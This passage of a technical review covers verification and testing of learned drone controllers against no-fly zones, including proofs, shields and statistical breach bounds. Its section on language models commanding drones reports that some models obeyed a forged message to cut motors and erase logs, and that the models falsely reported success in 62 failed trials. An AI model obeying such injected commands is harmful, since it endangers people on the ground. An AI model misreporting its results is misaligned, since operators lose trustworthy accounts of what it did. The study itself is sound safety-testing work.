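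In the method of Nath and colleagues, a large planner, which may have millions of parameters, generates a path, and a small network with two hidden layers of eight neurons flies the drone along it. They verify only the small network, the drone's motion and that particular path, so they don't have to verify the large network. For a quadcopter model with 12 state variables, flying for five seconds past a sphere in a five-metre cube, the calculation took 36 minutes on a desktop computer.

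The network was kept small because larger ones gave worse proofs. Larger controllers followed their training examples more closely, but their computed reachable sets were looser. For one planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed within a small area.

In flight, the method uses a library of paths prepared in advance. For each path, the tool has certified that the reachable set avoids every obstacle for every starting state in the chosen region. When the planner proposes a new path, the drone flies the most similar one from the library. In simulations of a quadcopter in a vertical plane, 78.5 percent of one planner's paths were safe when the drone executed them directly, and 94.4 percent were safe when the small network followed them.

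This approach suits airspace rules well because the reachable sets don't depend on where the zones are. If an authority closes an area at short notice, a program can compare the stored sets with the new zone instead of repeating the whole verification. Checking a grid of stored sets against new obstacles took about 0.12 seconds. But the drone can fly only the paths in its library, and a six-kilometre delivery would need much longer paths than the five-second flights tested.

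### A learned barrier function without a proof

A control barrier function is hard to design by hand for vehicles with complicated motion, so some researchers train a neural network to act as one. Training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states, so the function may be wrong between them.

Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function of this kind on a simulated wheeled vehicle following a planned path. The function was supposed to override unsafe commands, but only 46.4 percent of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They certified their own small controller as safe for every starting state in the same region.

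The test covered one learned function on one simple vehicle, so the figure doesn't estimate how often learned barrier functions fail in general. The test does show that an unverified function meant to guarantee safety can fail more than half the time. The problem is the missing proof, not the learning. In the 2026 competition, tools proved six learned safety functions valid throughout their state spaces and found errors in six others.

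### Controllers that see through a camera

A drone that steers by camera is much harder to verify, because the tool needs to know every image the camera might produce at each position. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so limits on how much each pixel can vary would have to be too loose to prove anything.

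They solve this by cutting the scene into objects and calculating how each one moves in the image as the state changes. If a robot arm turns by between 45 and 50 degrees, for example, its pixels rotate by the same amount. They use this to derive guaranteed upper and lower limits for each pixel, then pass these limits through the controller. They demonstrated the method on simple drawn images of three classic control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A view over a city has far more objects and no simple formula for how they look.

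The alternative is to train a second network to generate the images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator that takes the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. The tool can then check whether the vehicle is safe under every level of lighting within a range. Earlier generators used random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof about a range of those numbers didn't correspond to any clear set of conditions.

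One paper tests its verification method on a car that has to brake for an obstacle, a problem similar to a drone approaching a fence. With an earlier generator and grey images, a previous tool left 38 percent of the starting states undecided, and the new method decided all of them. With colour images and the new generator, the new method decided more than 80 percent. States from which the car crashes also count as decided, so these figures measure the tools' progress rather than the car's safety.

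A proof that relies on generated images applies to the real vehicle only as far as those images match what its camera would record. For no-fly zones, the proof also has to cover the map and the position estimate, because a legal boundary doesn't appear in camera images.

### Networks that cannot output a forbidden command

A designer can build a neural network so that its output always satisfies the constraint, rather than train it first and then try to prove that it does. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a final layer that takes the network's proposed command and a list of limits, each of which must be linear in the command. Barrier conditions usually have this form.

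Suppose a drone is near the corner of a fence and may fly east at no more than 3 metres per second and north at no more than 2. The layer works like this:

1. If the proposed command satisfies every limit, the layer passes it on unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it moves the command onto each limit separately, and also onto combinations of limits.
3. It discards every result that breaks another limit.
4. It outputs the remaining result that is closest to the original proposal.

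If the network proposes 5 metres per second east and 1 north, the layer outputs 3 east and 1 north. If the network proposes 5 east and 4 north, correcting only one speed would leave the other over its limit, so the layer outputs 3 east and 2 north. With ten limits and three commands, the layer considers up to 130 candidates.

The layer resembles a shield, but it is part of the network during training, so the network can learn to move along a limit instead of just stopping at it. The network can also learn the gain *γ*, which the designer of an ordinary shield has to choose. In a simple navigation task, a badly chosen fixed gain kept most methods from reaching the goal. With a learned gain, the network with the layer reached the goal and broke none of its limits. A network trained only with a penalty for breaking the limits broke them in 2.7 percent of checks.

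Zhao and colleagues then applied the method to geofencing for a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, using the barrier functions of Molnar and colleagues described in the section on shields. The network had 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about a million parameters, and learned to imitate an existing controller. Across five training runs, it satisfied every constraint in the tests and turned the aircraft away from the fences. The reachable-set methods described above would probably give very loose results for a network this large, but this guarantee doesn't depend on size because it comes from the final layer and holds whatever the other layers output.

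The guarantee holds only if the barrier function is valid for the real aircraft, whose equations of motion must be known, and at least one command satisfies all the limits at once. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so two fences that meet at a sharp angle could leave it with no such command, and the designer has to rule that out separately. The theorem also assumes that the command changes continuously with the aircraft's state, except for occasional jumps, but a flight computer holds each command until the next update.

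### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a drone stays out of a zone applies only to a mathematical model of the drone. The proof in the one-neuron example is correct, but its motion model has no wind. If a light wind pushed the drone 0.1 metres towards the fence every second, the drone would eventually cross it. At 2 metres from the fence the network commands a speed of zero, and it can never command the drone to back away, so the drone would drift across about 20 seconds later. A tool can include a range of winds, as Nath and colleagues do for disturbances in general, but the proof then covers only winds within that range.

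The example also gives the network the exact distance. On a real drone, the network receives an estimate from sensors, so the proof has to state how wrong the estimate may be. Many proofs also check the drone's state only at fixed time steps. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 0.75 metres between checks, enough to clip the corner of a zone unless the designer enlarges the zone.

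Rounding can also cause errors, as it did for the point-in-polygon algorithms. Ladner and colleagues note that the result for an input very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

The proof also doesn't cover the zone file, so it can't reveal a wrong or outdated boundary. If the policy receives the zones as inputs, a proof could in principle cover every possible layout, but each zone makes the problem larger. Tan and colleagues describe each obstacle with five numbers, so four obstacles add 20 inputs. Splitting the range of each of these inputs in half just once would produce about a million regions to check.

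A reachable-set proof applies to one exact set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. For a controller as small as the ones above, the proof takes minutes or perhaps an hour, and a company could automate it. The new network may fail the check, and then the company has to keep flying the old one. A network with a constraint layer doesn't need a new proof after retraining, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the weights that retraining changes.

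## Measuring compliance by testing

Wind, sensor errors and outdated zone files are hard to include in a proof, but a tester can cover them by flying the whole drone and counting how often it breaks a rule. This works for a network of any size and doesn't require access to its weights. Other people can also repeat the flights and check the count. For example, Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues published the missions, test scenarios and scoring from a 2025 competition for drone-testing tools (*ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*, 2025).

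Testing can also reveal faults outside the neural network, which a proof about the network would not. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic faults in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots. In one, PX4 accepted a new no-fly zone during a flight but did not reliably recheck the route it had already loaded, so the drone could fly into the new zone.

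### A compliance test from start to finish

For the parcel drone, a tester could check three rules: stay out of the prison's airspace, stay below 120 metres, and fly no faster than 15 metres per second. The test might go like this:

1. List the conditions the drone will meet in service, such as zone layouts, winds, loads and position errors, and how often each occurs.
2. Draw a zone layout, a starting state and the weather at random from that list. Save the random seed so that others can recreate the flight.
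3. Fly the complete flight software in a simulator and record the drone's true position and speed, not just its own estimates.
4. Calculate the robustness for each rule separately.
5. Classify the flight as passed, failed or invalid.
6. After all the flights, report how often the drone broke each rule, how deep the breaches were and how long they lasted.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) labels a flight "invalid" if the situation being tested never arose. For example, if the simulator freezes at take-off, the drone never enters the prison's airspace, and counting that flight as a pass would understate the breach rate. The classification can also be wrong. Three of the eleven kinds of failure reported by the paper's tool, SaFUZZ, were false alarms, because its decision tree lacked some of the autopilot's rules.

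A pass-or-fail result does not show near misses. Suppose two policies each fly 1,000 times without entering the zone. The first comes within a metre of it on 40 flights, and the second never comes closer than 14 metres. Both pass every test, but a slightly stronger wind would probably push the first into the zone.

The depth and duration of a breach help to explain it. If a drone clips the corner of a prison's no-fly zone by 40 centimetres for a third of a second, a wider buffer may be enough to prevent it. If the drone flies straight over the middle of the prison, the policy probably did not respond to the zone.

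### How much a clean record shows

If a drone breaches a rule on a fraction *p* of its flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *N* flights is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

| Flights without a breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
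| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A drone that breached the rule on more than 0.3 percent of flights would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing a thousand flights without a breach. The 0.3 percent is therefore an upper bound on the breach rate, not an estimate of it. If there is one breach in *N* flights, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*, so the tester would need about 1,600 flights to show a rate of at most 0.3 percent.

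Demonstrating very low rates takes a lot of computing. One detailed simulation can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). At five minutes each, three million flights would take one computer about 29 years, or a thousand computers about ten days. The tool in that paper therefore screens tests with a cruder simulator that runs about ten times faster.

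The bound also holds only if the flights are independent. Suppose a tester flies 100 times in each of ten zone layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the drone breaches. The 1,000 flights then count as only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Splitting each flight into thousands of position readings doesn't add independent tests, because each reading depends on the one before.

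Nath and colleagues raise a similar objection to conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on past data to predict a range for new data. The method assumes that the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Data from a drone in flight often violate this assumption, because each command changes what the drone observes next.

Even if the flights are independent, the bound applies only to the tested mix of conditions. If storms make up one flight in 20 and cause all the breaches, an overall breach rate of 0.3 percent means a rate of 6 percent in storms.

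### Searching for failures

A drone that rarely fails will pass almost every random test, so testers also look for failures deliberately. A search program runs a scenario, changes something, such as the wind or the position of a zone, and runs it again. If the robustness falls, the program keeps the change and continues from there. A drop in clearance from 12 metres to 7 and then to 3 shows that the changes are bringing the drone closer to a failure, which a series of passes would not show.

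Since 2024, teams have competed to find failures in drone obstacle avoidance through simulated flights. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, in which each team wrote a program that placed up to four boxes near a simulated drone's route. The aim was to make a drone using PX4's obstacle-avoidance software hit a box or fly within 1.5 metres of one, while leaving a possible way through. Closer approaches earned more points. Each program could use 200 simulated flights per mission, and all six entrants found valid failures in at least five of the six missions. The task was much the same in 2026, when the software-testing conference ICST was one of the hosts.

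These competitions test hand-written avoidance software with solid boxes as obstacles. The same search would work for a learned controller and a no-fly zone, with signed distance to the zone's boundary as the score.

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) sped up the search with a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. They trained it on 2,716 simulated flights with randomly generated layouts, then used it to screen many new layouts and simulated only the most promising. The drone came within 1.5 metres of a box on about 10 percent of the training flights and 42 percent of the 900 flights chosen with the surrogate.

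The avoidance software was the same in both sets of flights, so the higher figure mainly reflects harder layouts. A search selects scenarios because they are dangerous, regardless of how often they occur in service, so the failures it finds show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often. A search that finds no failures doesn't justify the 3/*N* bound either, because its flights are not a random sample.

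Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. A reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, while the drone's own controller flies as usual. The program earns reward for causing a breach and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. Two independent gusts that each have a probability of 1 in 100 would lose it less reward than a single gust with a probability of 1 in a million, because the pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000. This gives the tester a likely route to failure, but not the total probability of failure.

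Other searches start from the autopilots' code. Liang and colleagues used language models to read it, suggest possible faults, write simulator tests for them and check the flight logs. The models tested 193 suggestions and reported 147 as faults. Human experts rejected 40 of these, and two of the remaining 107 were duplicates. One confirmed fault affected drones in a narrow gap between two no-fly zones. The manoeuvre for leaving one zone could carry the drone into the other, so the drone might go back and forth until an operator took over.

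Chambers and colleagues varied the timing of pilot commands, the geofence settings and the satellite-signal noise in 11,160 simulated flights of a search-and-rescue system. They found seven faults in how the drone changed flight modes. The system's developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

Test scenarios can also come from real incidents. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone that reached its geofence with no action set for it to take there. It switched modes, climbed rapidly and flew north, because the pilot had accidentally left the throttle slightly above neutral. The researchers turned the incident into tests with different fence settings, throttle positions and winds.

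### Estimating the rate of rare breaches

Rare-event sampling also concentrates on dangerous flights, but it corrects for having made them more common. In importance sampling, the tester gives each breach a weight:

estimated breach rate = (sum of *p*/*q* over all breaches) / *N*

Here *p* is the probability of that flight's conditions in service, and *q* is their probability in the test.

Suppose a strong gust hits one flight in 10,000 and pushes the drone into a restricted zone half the time. In 1,000 ordinary test flights, the tester would probably not see such a gust. If the tester adds such a gust to half of the flights, about 250 will end in a breach. Each breach has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one flight in 20,000.

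Another method, called splitting, estimates the breach rate in stages. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 simulated flights and one in ten comes within 30 metres of the zone. The tester restarts copies of those flights from that point, with new random gusts, and counts how many come within 25 metres. If the proportion is one in ten at each of six stages, the last of which is a breach, the estimated breach rate is one in a million. This takes about 6,000 simulations instead of several million.

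Both methods need accurate probabilities for the conditions drones meet in service. If the gust actually hits one flight in 1,000, the true breach rate in the first example is ten times the estimate. A tester who exaggerates only the wind will learn little about breaches with other causes, such as an outdated zone file.

### Language models commanding drones

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes tests of drones commanded by language models. The model receives an order in plain English and sends commands such as "take off" or "go to this point". A safety layer checks each command against a geofence and limits on height and speed before the autopilot, PX4 or ArduPilot, carries it out.

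The 1,037 scored trials covered ten standard missions and some extra tasks, and 27 of the trials used real quadcopters. The models failed 123 trials, or 11.9 percent, but this figure doesn't measure how often they broke the rules, because most of the failures were unfinished or badly flown missions. The most common failure was sending the next command before the drone had reached its destination.

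Ramos Silva and Burke scored fence breaches separately in only one mission, which ordered the drone to fly 50 kilometres north, far beyond the fence. In the mission's 110 main simulated trials, the drone never left the permitted area. The model refused the order in 48 trials, and the safety layer blocked the flight in the other 62.

By the 3/*N* rule, 110 clean trials would give an upper bound of 2.7 percent on the failure rate of the model and safety layer together. The safety layer acted in only 62 of them, which would give 4.8 percent for that layer alone. However, the trials were far from independent, because each model received the same order to fly to the same point 50 kilometres away. A target that distant is also easy to reject. The mission did not test whether a drone flying beside the fence in a strong wind would stay inside.

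In another mission, the model received a forged message with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The height limit stopped every attempt to climb, but some models completed the safety layer's confirmation step and cut the motors. These trials also count towards the 123 failures, so the total includes both dangerous actions and unfinished tasks.

A pass shows only that the drone met the conditions the scoring program checks. One mission required the drone to hover for about ten seconds. In 110 simulated trials, it hovered for between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 26 trials were within two seconds of the requested time. All 110 passed because the program checked the height and the landing but not the time. A compliance test would need a separate check for a deadline, such as leaving a newly active zone within 60 seconds. The models' own reports would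 not be a good substitute, since the models reported success in 62 of the 123 failed trials.

The 27 real trials took place inside a net, with a geofence just inside it, a 3-metre ceiling, a speed cap of 2 metres per second and a safety pilot. Twenty-five passed, and in the other two the model aborted the mission. Even 27 independent flights without a breach would show only that the breach rate is below about 11 percent. Ramos Silva and Burke present the real flights as demonstrations and do not calculate a rate from them.

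### From simulation to real flight

Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six of their simulated failures with a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred again. The other two involved the geofence. In simulation, the drone had ignored the pilot's attempt to take control after a fence alert, or responded late, but the real drone responded correctly. The real geofence also behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected. The two failures that did not recur were false alarms, but a simulator that models geofences poorly could also miss real breaches.

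Real flights can also give misleading results if the tester relies on the drone's own instruments. On one of Ramos Silva and Burke's quadcopters, nearby electronics warmed the pressure sensor that measured height. When air from the propellers cooled the sensor at take-off, the autopilot registered a false climb and descended to correct it, while the displayed height stayed steady. A tester therefore needs an independent measurement of the drone's position, for example from cameras on the ground.

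A tester can measure the gap between simulation and reality by flying the same scenarios in both. Suppose that in 30 such pairs, the real drone comes at most 4 metres closer to the zone than the simulated one. A simulated clearance of 3 metres should then not count as a safe pass. By the 3/*N* rule, the real drone could still come more than 4 metres closer in as many as 10 percent of flights.

### What to test again after a change

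A company that retrains its policy needs to test it on a new set of random flights. It should first rerun the scenarios in which earlier versions failed, because there are usually few of them and they quickly reveal old faults. Passing them is weak evidence about the overall breach rate, especially if the company also trained on them. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for tools that choose which old tests to run first, but the tests were for self-driving cars and only one tool entered.

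Repeated attempts also weaken the 3/*N* bound. A policy that breaches a rule on 0.3 percent of flights has about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 flights without a breach. If a company trains 20 such policies and tests each one separately, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will complete its flights without a breach. The company should therefore report every attempt and test the version it chooses on new flights.

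An operator may need to retest even without retraining anything, because the vendor could revise or withdraw the model. Two of the eleven main model configurations in Ramos Silva and Burke's study were preview versions, which are subject to such changes.

A new zone may need less testing if the policy receives zones as inputs. If the original test included many zones similar to the new one in size, shape and spacing, the measured rate should still apply. A different kind of layout needs new test flights because a policy can do worse there. Tan and colleagues' policy, for example, did worse among more crowded obstacles.

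Testers should check the software around the learned controller after every zone change, confirming that the drone loads the new file, rechecks its route, and still has lawful places to land. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 did not consistently check a newly set home position against no-fly zones, so a drone returning home in an emergency could fly into one.

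## Whether guarantees hold when the map, the position or the aircraft model is wrong

Engineers who rely on a runtime shield or a proof expect no breaches at all, but the guarantee assumes that the zone data, the position estimate and the aircraft model are correct. In service, all three are usually somewhat wrong. Supporters of testing see this as a reason to trust only measured results, while those who favor shields and proofs try to account for the errors in the guarantee.

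### A late stop from the wrong place

The drone in the earlier example flies towards a fence at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A shield that intervenes as late as possible commands full braking 40 metres from the fence. With perfect information, the drone stops exactly at the fence.

Suppose the position estimate is wrong by 5 metres, so the drone is really 35 metres from the fence when the shield acts, and the brakes take effect half a second late. The drone covers 10 metres in that time, which leaves 25 metres for a stop that needs 40. It crosses the fence at about 12 metres per second and stops 15 metres inside the zone, even though the shield's arithmetic was correct.

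A delay of half a second is realistic. Lee's simulated quadcopter did not respond to a new velocity command for 0.24 seconds, then closed about 63 percent of the remaining gap to the commanded velocity every half-second. Together, the initial delay and the gradual response would add almost 15 metres to the stopping distance from 20 metres per second.

Wind and a weak battery reduce how hard a drone can brake. A quadcopter brakes by leaning back, so that part of its thrust acts against its motion while the rest carries its weight. For example, a heavily loaded drone whose maximum thrust is 1.12 times its weight can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared without losing height. If a weak battery cuts the maximum thrust by 4 percent, to 1.08 times the drone's weight, the braking falls by a fifth, to 4 metres per second squared. A wind that pushes the drone towards the fence might reduce it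 by another 1 metre per second squared.

| Errors included | Braking | Where the drone stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 m/s² | at the fence |
| Half-second delay | 5 m/s² | 10 m inside |
| Delay and position error | 5 m/s² | 15 m inside |
| Delay, position error and wind | 4 m/s² | 25 m inside |
| All of these and a weak battery | 3 m/s² | 42 m inside |

A weak battery can also make a detour impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime filters mostly detect local dangers such as collisions. It adds a check on whether a command leaves the vehicle enough budget to finish the trip without entering restricted regions. The work concerns cars, but an ordinary drone shield could also approve every turn of a detour that the battery cannot complete.

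A shield can allow for a wrong aircraft model by working with a range of models. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulated a quadcopter with six uncertain parameters. An ordinary shield with a backup manoeuvre let the drone leave the safe region. The adaptive shield kept it inside by allowing for every parameter value in a starting range, and became less cautious as flight data narrowed that range. This works only if the true values lie within the starting range.

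### A planner that learned its own errors

The Constitutional Controller is a planner that accounts for a drone's control errors when it checks the rules. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) tested it with a palm-sized Crazyflie quadcopter flying among coloured blocks. Red blocks marked no-fly zones. The drone had to keep its distance from yellow blocks and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones. It flew back and forth between two blue landing pads, and could take a short route between yellow blocks, a longer one with a speed limit, or an even longer one with no restrictions.

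The researchers first recorded how far the drone strayed from its commanded position during test flights. They then trained a neural network to model how this error depended on speed, heading and controller settings. The planner averaged the probability of compliance over all the positions where the drone might be.

Suppose a path passes 20 centimetres from a yellow block and the rule requires 10. If the drone's position error has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the drone keeps the required distance with a probability above 99.9 percent. At a higher speed, the standard deviation might rise to 10 centimetres, which would lower the probability to 84 percent.

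For comparison, the researchers used ProMis, their earlier planner, with the same rules and map but no information about the drone's control errors. Each planner flew 15 times at each of three speeds. ProMis always chose the short route and crashed in 11 of its 45 flights, all at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller switched to a safer route at that speed and did not crash in any of its 45 flights.

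The difference at the highest speed, 11 crashes in 15 flights against none in 15, is too large to be chance. It is good evidence that a planner given every rule can still fail because it plans for more precise flight than the drone can achieve. However, 15 flights without a crash only put the crash rate below about 18 percent. The learned errors also reflect the conditions of the test flights, and would have to be learned again for a drone carrying parcels in gusty wind.

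The planner also weighs compliance against travel time, so lowering the weight on compliance will produce riskier routes. The experiment used the manufacturer's conventional PID controller for low-level flight control. The method treats that controller as a black box, so it could in principle work with a learned one, but the experiment did not test this.

### A shield without a guarantee

Lee's forest drone, Aero-VPA, does have a learned controller. After the first policy failed every mission, Lee retrained it with corrections from a planning program and added a shield. The shield stores the points where the depth camera has detected obstacles and limits the drone's speed towards each one. The limit falls to zero 55 centimetres from the point. A theorem shows that a drone under this limit never gets closer than that to a fixed point, provided it follows its commands exactly.

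Lee then lists four ways in which the working shield departs from the theorem, and states that it carries no safety guarantee:

- The drone follows its commands with a delay. The shield compensates by checking the limit at a predicted position 0.4 seconds ahead, which is only a rough correction.
- When several obstacles are close, the shield corrects the command for one after another. Backing away from one tree can increase the speed towards another.
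- The shield knows only about obstacles that the camera saw nearby in the last 15 seconds, and the depth readings may be wrong.
- It assumes that obstacles stay still.

A shield for no-fly zones would face similar problems. It couldn't account for a zone missing from the file, just as a shield for obstacles can't account for a tree the camera didn't detect. A restriction around a moving vehicle would pose the same kind of problem as a moving obstacle.

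Over 180 simulated missions, the shield still cut the crash rate from 72.2 to 22.2 percent and raised the completion rate from 21.1 to 52.2 percent, but timeouts rose from 2.8 to 23.3 percent. The drone averaged only about 1.2 metres per second, so these results are weak evidence of how a shield would perform at delivery speeds.

A backup manoeuvre needs as much checking as the controller it replaces. In tests of an early version of Lee's system, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Eight of the ten collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera, because the recovery manoeuvre moved the drone in directions the camera didn't cover. Lee then slowed the manoeuvre and held it to the same speed limits as the policy.

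### Faults between the modules

A shield can also fail because another part of the aircraft sends it bad data. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* looks for such faults in a proposed flight test. A neural network would steer one aircraft into formation with another, and a shield would prevent collisions and fence crossings. The analysts went through the signals between the modules and asked what would happen if each one was wrong, missing, early or late. They then wrote a requirement for each case:

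| Fault | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| A position report is wrong | The shield compares it with earlier reports and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot if it is implausible |
| The shield answers too late | It must finish its calculation within part of the time available |
| Two modules use different units | Both must use the same units and data format |
| The crew changes the geofence in flight | The change takes effect while the pilot is flying, and the pilot gets an alert if the aircraft can't respect it |
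| No safe command exists | The shield alerts the pilot |

A unit error can be large. For example, a speed sent in feet per second to a module that expects knots would make the aircraft fly almost 70 percent too fast. A plausibility check might catch that, but it can miss a slow drift. If the position estimate drifts by half a metre per second, each reading is consistent with the previous one, yet the estimate is 30 metres off after a minute.

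The analysis is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't estimate how often any fault would occur. Many of its requirements also end with the onboard safety pilot taking over, so the designer of a parcel drone would have to replace each takeover with an automatic action.

### Outdated zones and lost positions

A plausibility check can't detect a zone that is missing from the file. Vagal and colleagues note that every geofence depends on an up-to-date database, and they list inaccurate geofences among the causes of incursions. If the file lacks a closure 400 metres across, the drone can fly 200 metres into it while satisfying every condition in its shield. A buffer doesn't help, because the software has no boundary to extend.

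A designer can limit how old the zone data may get. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and downloads the zones once a minute can fly 900 metres before it receives notice of a new closure. If it is then in the middle of a 400-metre zone, it needs another 13 seconds to leave. An authority that announced each closure about 75 seconds ahead would give this drone just enough time, as long as the radio link worked. If the link fails, the drone needs to land or turn back once its data reaches a fixed age. CEN's geo-awareness standard does not require any of these measures.

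The drone can usually tell when it has lost satellite positioning altogether. It can then estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but the position error grows with the square of the time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after a minute. It would exceed an 18-metre buffer after about 27 seconds. A drone that tries to hover may still drift with the wind, because it can't measure its position and correct for the drift. A camera that tracks the ground slows the growth of the position error.

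### Proofs that include position errors

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes position errors in a proof by combining the vehicle, its controller and its position estimator into one model. It then calculates the starting states from which the worst possible sequence of errors would lead to a failure.

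In one case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula is used to steer it from those estimates. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68 percent of those observed. The proof failed with limits that covered 99.7 percent, but it succeeded with other settings of the steering formula.

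About one estimation error in 310 was larger than the proof allows. If the aircraft made ten independent estimates a second, a 20-second run would have a 47 percent chance of containing at least one such error. The proof doesn't cover a run that contains one, although a single large error probably wouldn't take the aircraft off the runway, because the proof allows for the worst permitted errors throughout the run.

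In the other case study, a rover drives around obstacles in the dark, and its position error may grow by 0.1 metres every second. The researchers also tested one of its controllers with 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state. These tests missed many starting states from which the worst error sequence led to a collision.

How much this counts against testing depends on where the errors come from. Random noise may almost never produce the worst sequence of errors, so a tester could reasonably ignore that sequence. But an attacker who sends a drone false satellite signals can choose the errors, and random tests would then make the drone seem safer than it is.

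The method divides the possible states into a grid, which limits it to simple vehicles. At 100 points per variable, a quadcopter model with 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points.

### When no manoeuvre is legal

Constraints can contradict each other even when all the data is right. Suppose the parcel drone is flying north with the prison zone on its right, and another drone is closing in from the left. The parcel drone can move right at no more than 1 metre per second to respect the zone, but must move right at 3 metres per second or more to keep its distance from the other drone. No command meets both limits, so a theorem that assumes a permitted command exists does not apply.

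Many designers allow the limits to be violated but assign a penalty to each violation. If the penalty is the square of the violation, and separation from the other drone is weighted nine times as heavily as the zone, the command with the lowest total penalty is 2.8 metres per second to the right. That exceeds the zone's limit by 1.8 metres per second and is 0.2 below what separation requires. A strict ranking with separation first would give 3 metres per second, so the drone would keep the full required distance but move slightly faster towards the zone.

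The hazard analysis divides constraints into hard and soft. The shield enforces minimum separation and the geofence, which are hard. Staying out of another aircraft's jet wash is soft, so the network learns it in training and the safety pilot watches for violations. This division keeps soft constraints from blocking a necessary manoeuvre, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between the geofence and minimum separation, because both are hard.

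Another option is to switch to the backup manoeuvre when no command meets every limit, as *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* proposes. The theorem behind the Guardrails system that Singletary and colleagues tested requires the backup to end in a set of states that are all permitted. If an authority closes the airspace around a drone in flight, there may be no such set within reach, because hovering, circling and landing on the spot would all be breaches.

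The designer has to decide in advance which breach is least bad. In *DesCert* (2022), a drone that crosses its fence, or comes too close to it, because of wind or navigation error has five seconds to get back below its height limit or within its range. If it can't, it lands, reports its position and ends the mission. Landing is sensible over an empty field, but a drone over a prison would do better to leave by the shortest route.

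European guidance sets a similar order. In the version published by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, the operator first tries contingency procedures, such as returning home or landing at a prepared site, and then emergency procedures, such as landing as soon as possible or ending the flight. The guidance does not rank the laws these manoeuvres might break.

### Allowing for the errors

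The simplest remedy is a larger margin. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, based on guidance from the German aviation authority, adds the autopilot's error in holding a position and the braking distance to the earlier buffer sum. For a drone at 20 metres per second, errors totalling 7 metres, a one-second reaction and braking at 5 metres per second squared give a margin of 67 metres. This would have been enough for the drone in the first example with the delay and position error, when it needed 55 metres. With the wind and the weak battery it needed 82 metres, so it would still have crossed the fence.

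The designer could assume the weakest braking the drone could have, but this would close more lawful airspace. Slowing down near a zone is often less restrictive. At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives 27 metres.

A second source of position helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If each source is badly wrong once in 1,000 readings and the failures are independent, both are wrong once in a million. When they disagree, the drone can act on whichever position is closer to the zone. Corrections to satellite positions, such as those broadcast by the European service EGNOS, are expected to play a key role in precise drone flight (EGNOS, 2025). But they don't remove errors caused by reflections from nearby buildings, so they are not a fully independent check.

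A camera could provide that check, but a neural network that interprets the images may give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty can fail in unusual conditions. It therefore adapts a test from satellite navigation, in which a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs checks whether their signals agree.

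Some researchers replace the absolute guarantee with a probability. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that filters with probabilistic guarantees can be less cautious when the drone estimates its state better. As with ProMis, the probability of compliance can be high at each moment but much lower over the whole flight.

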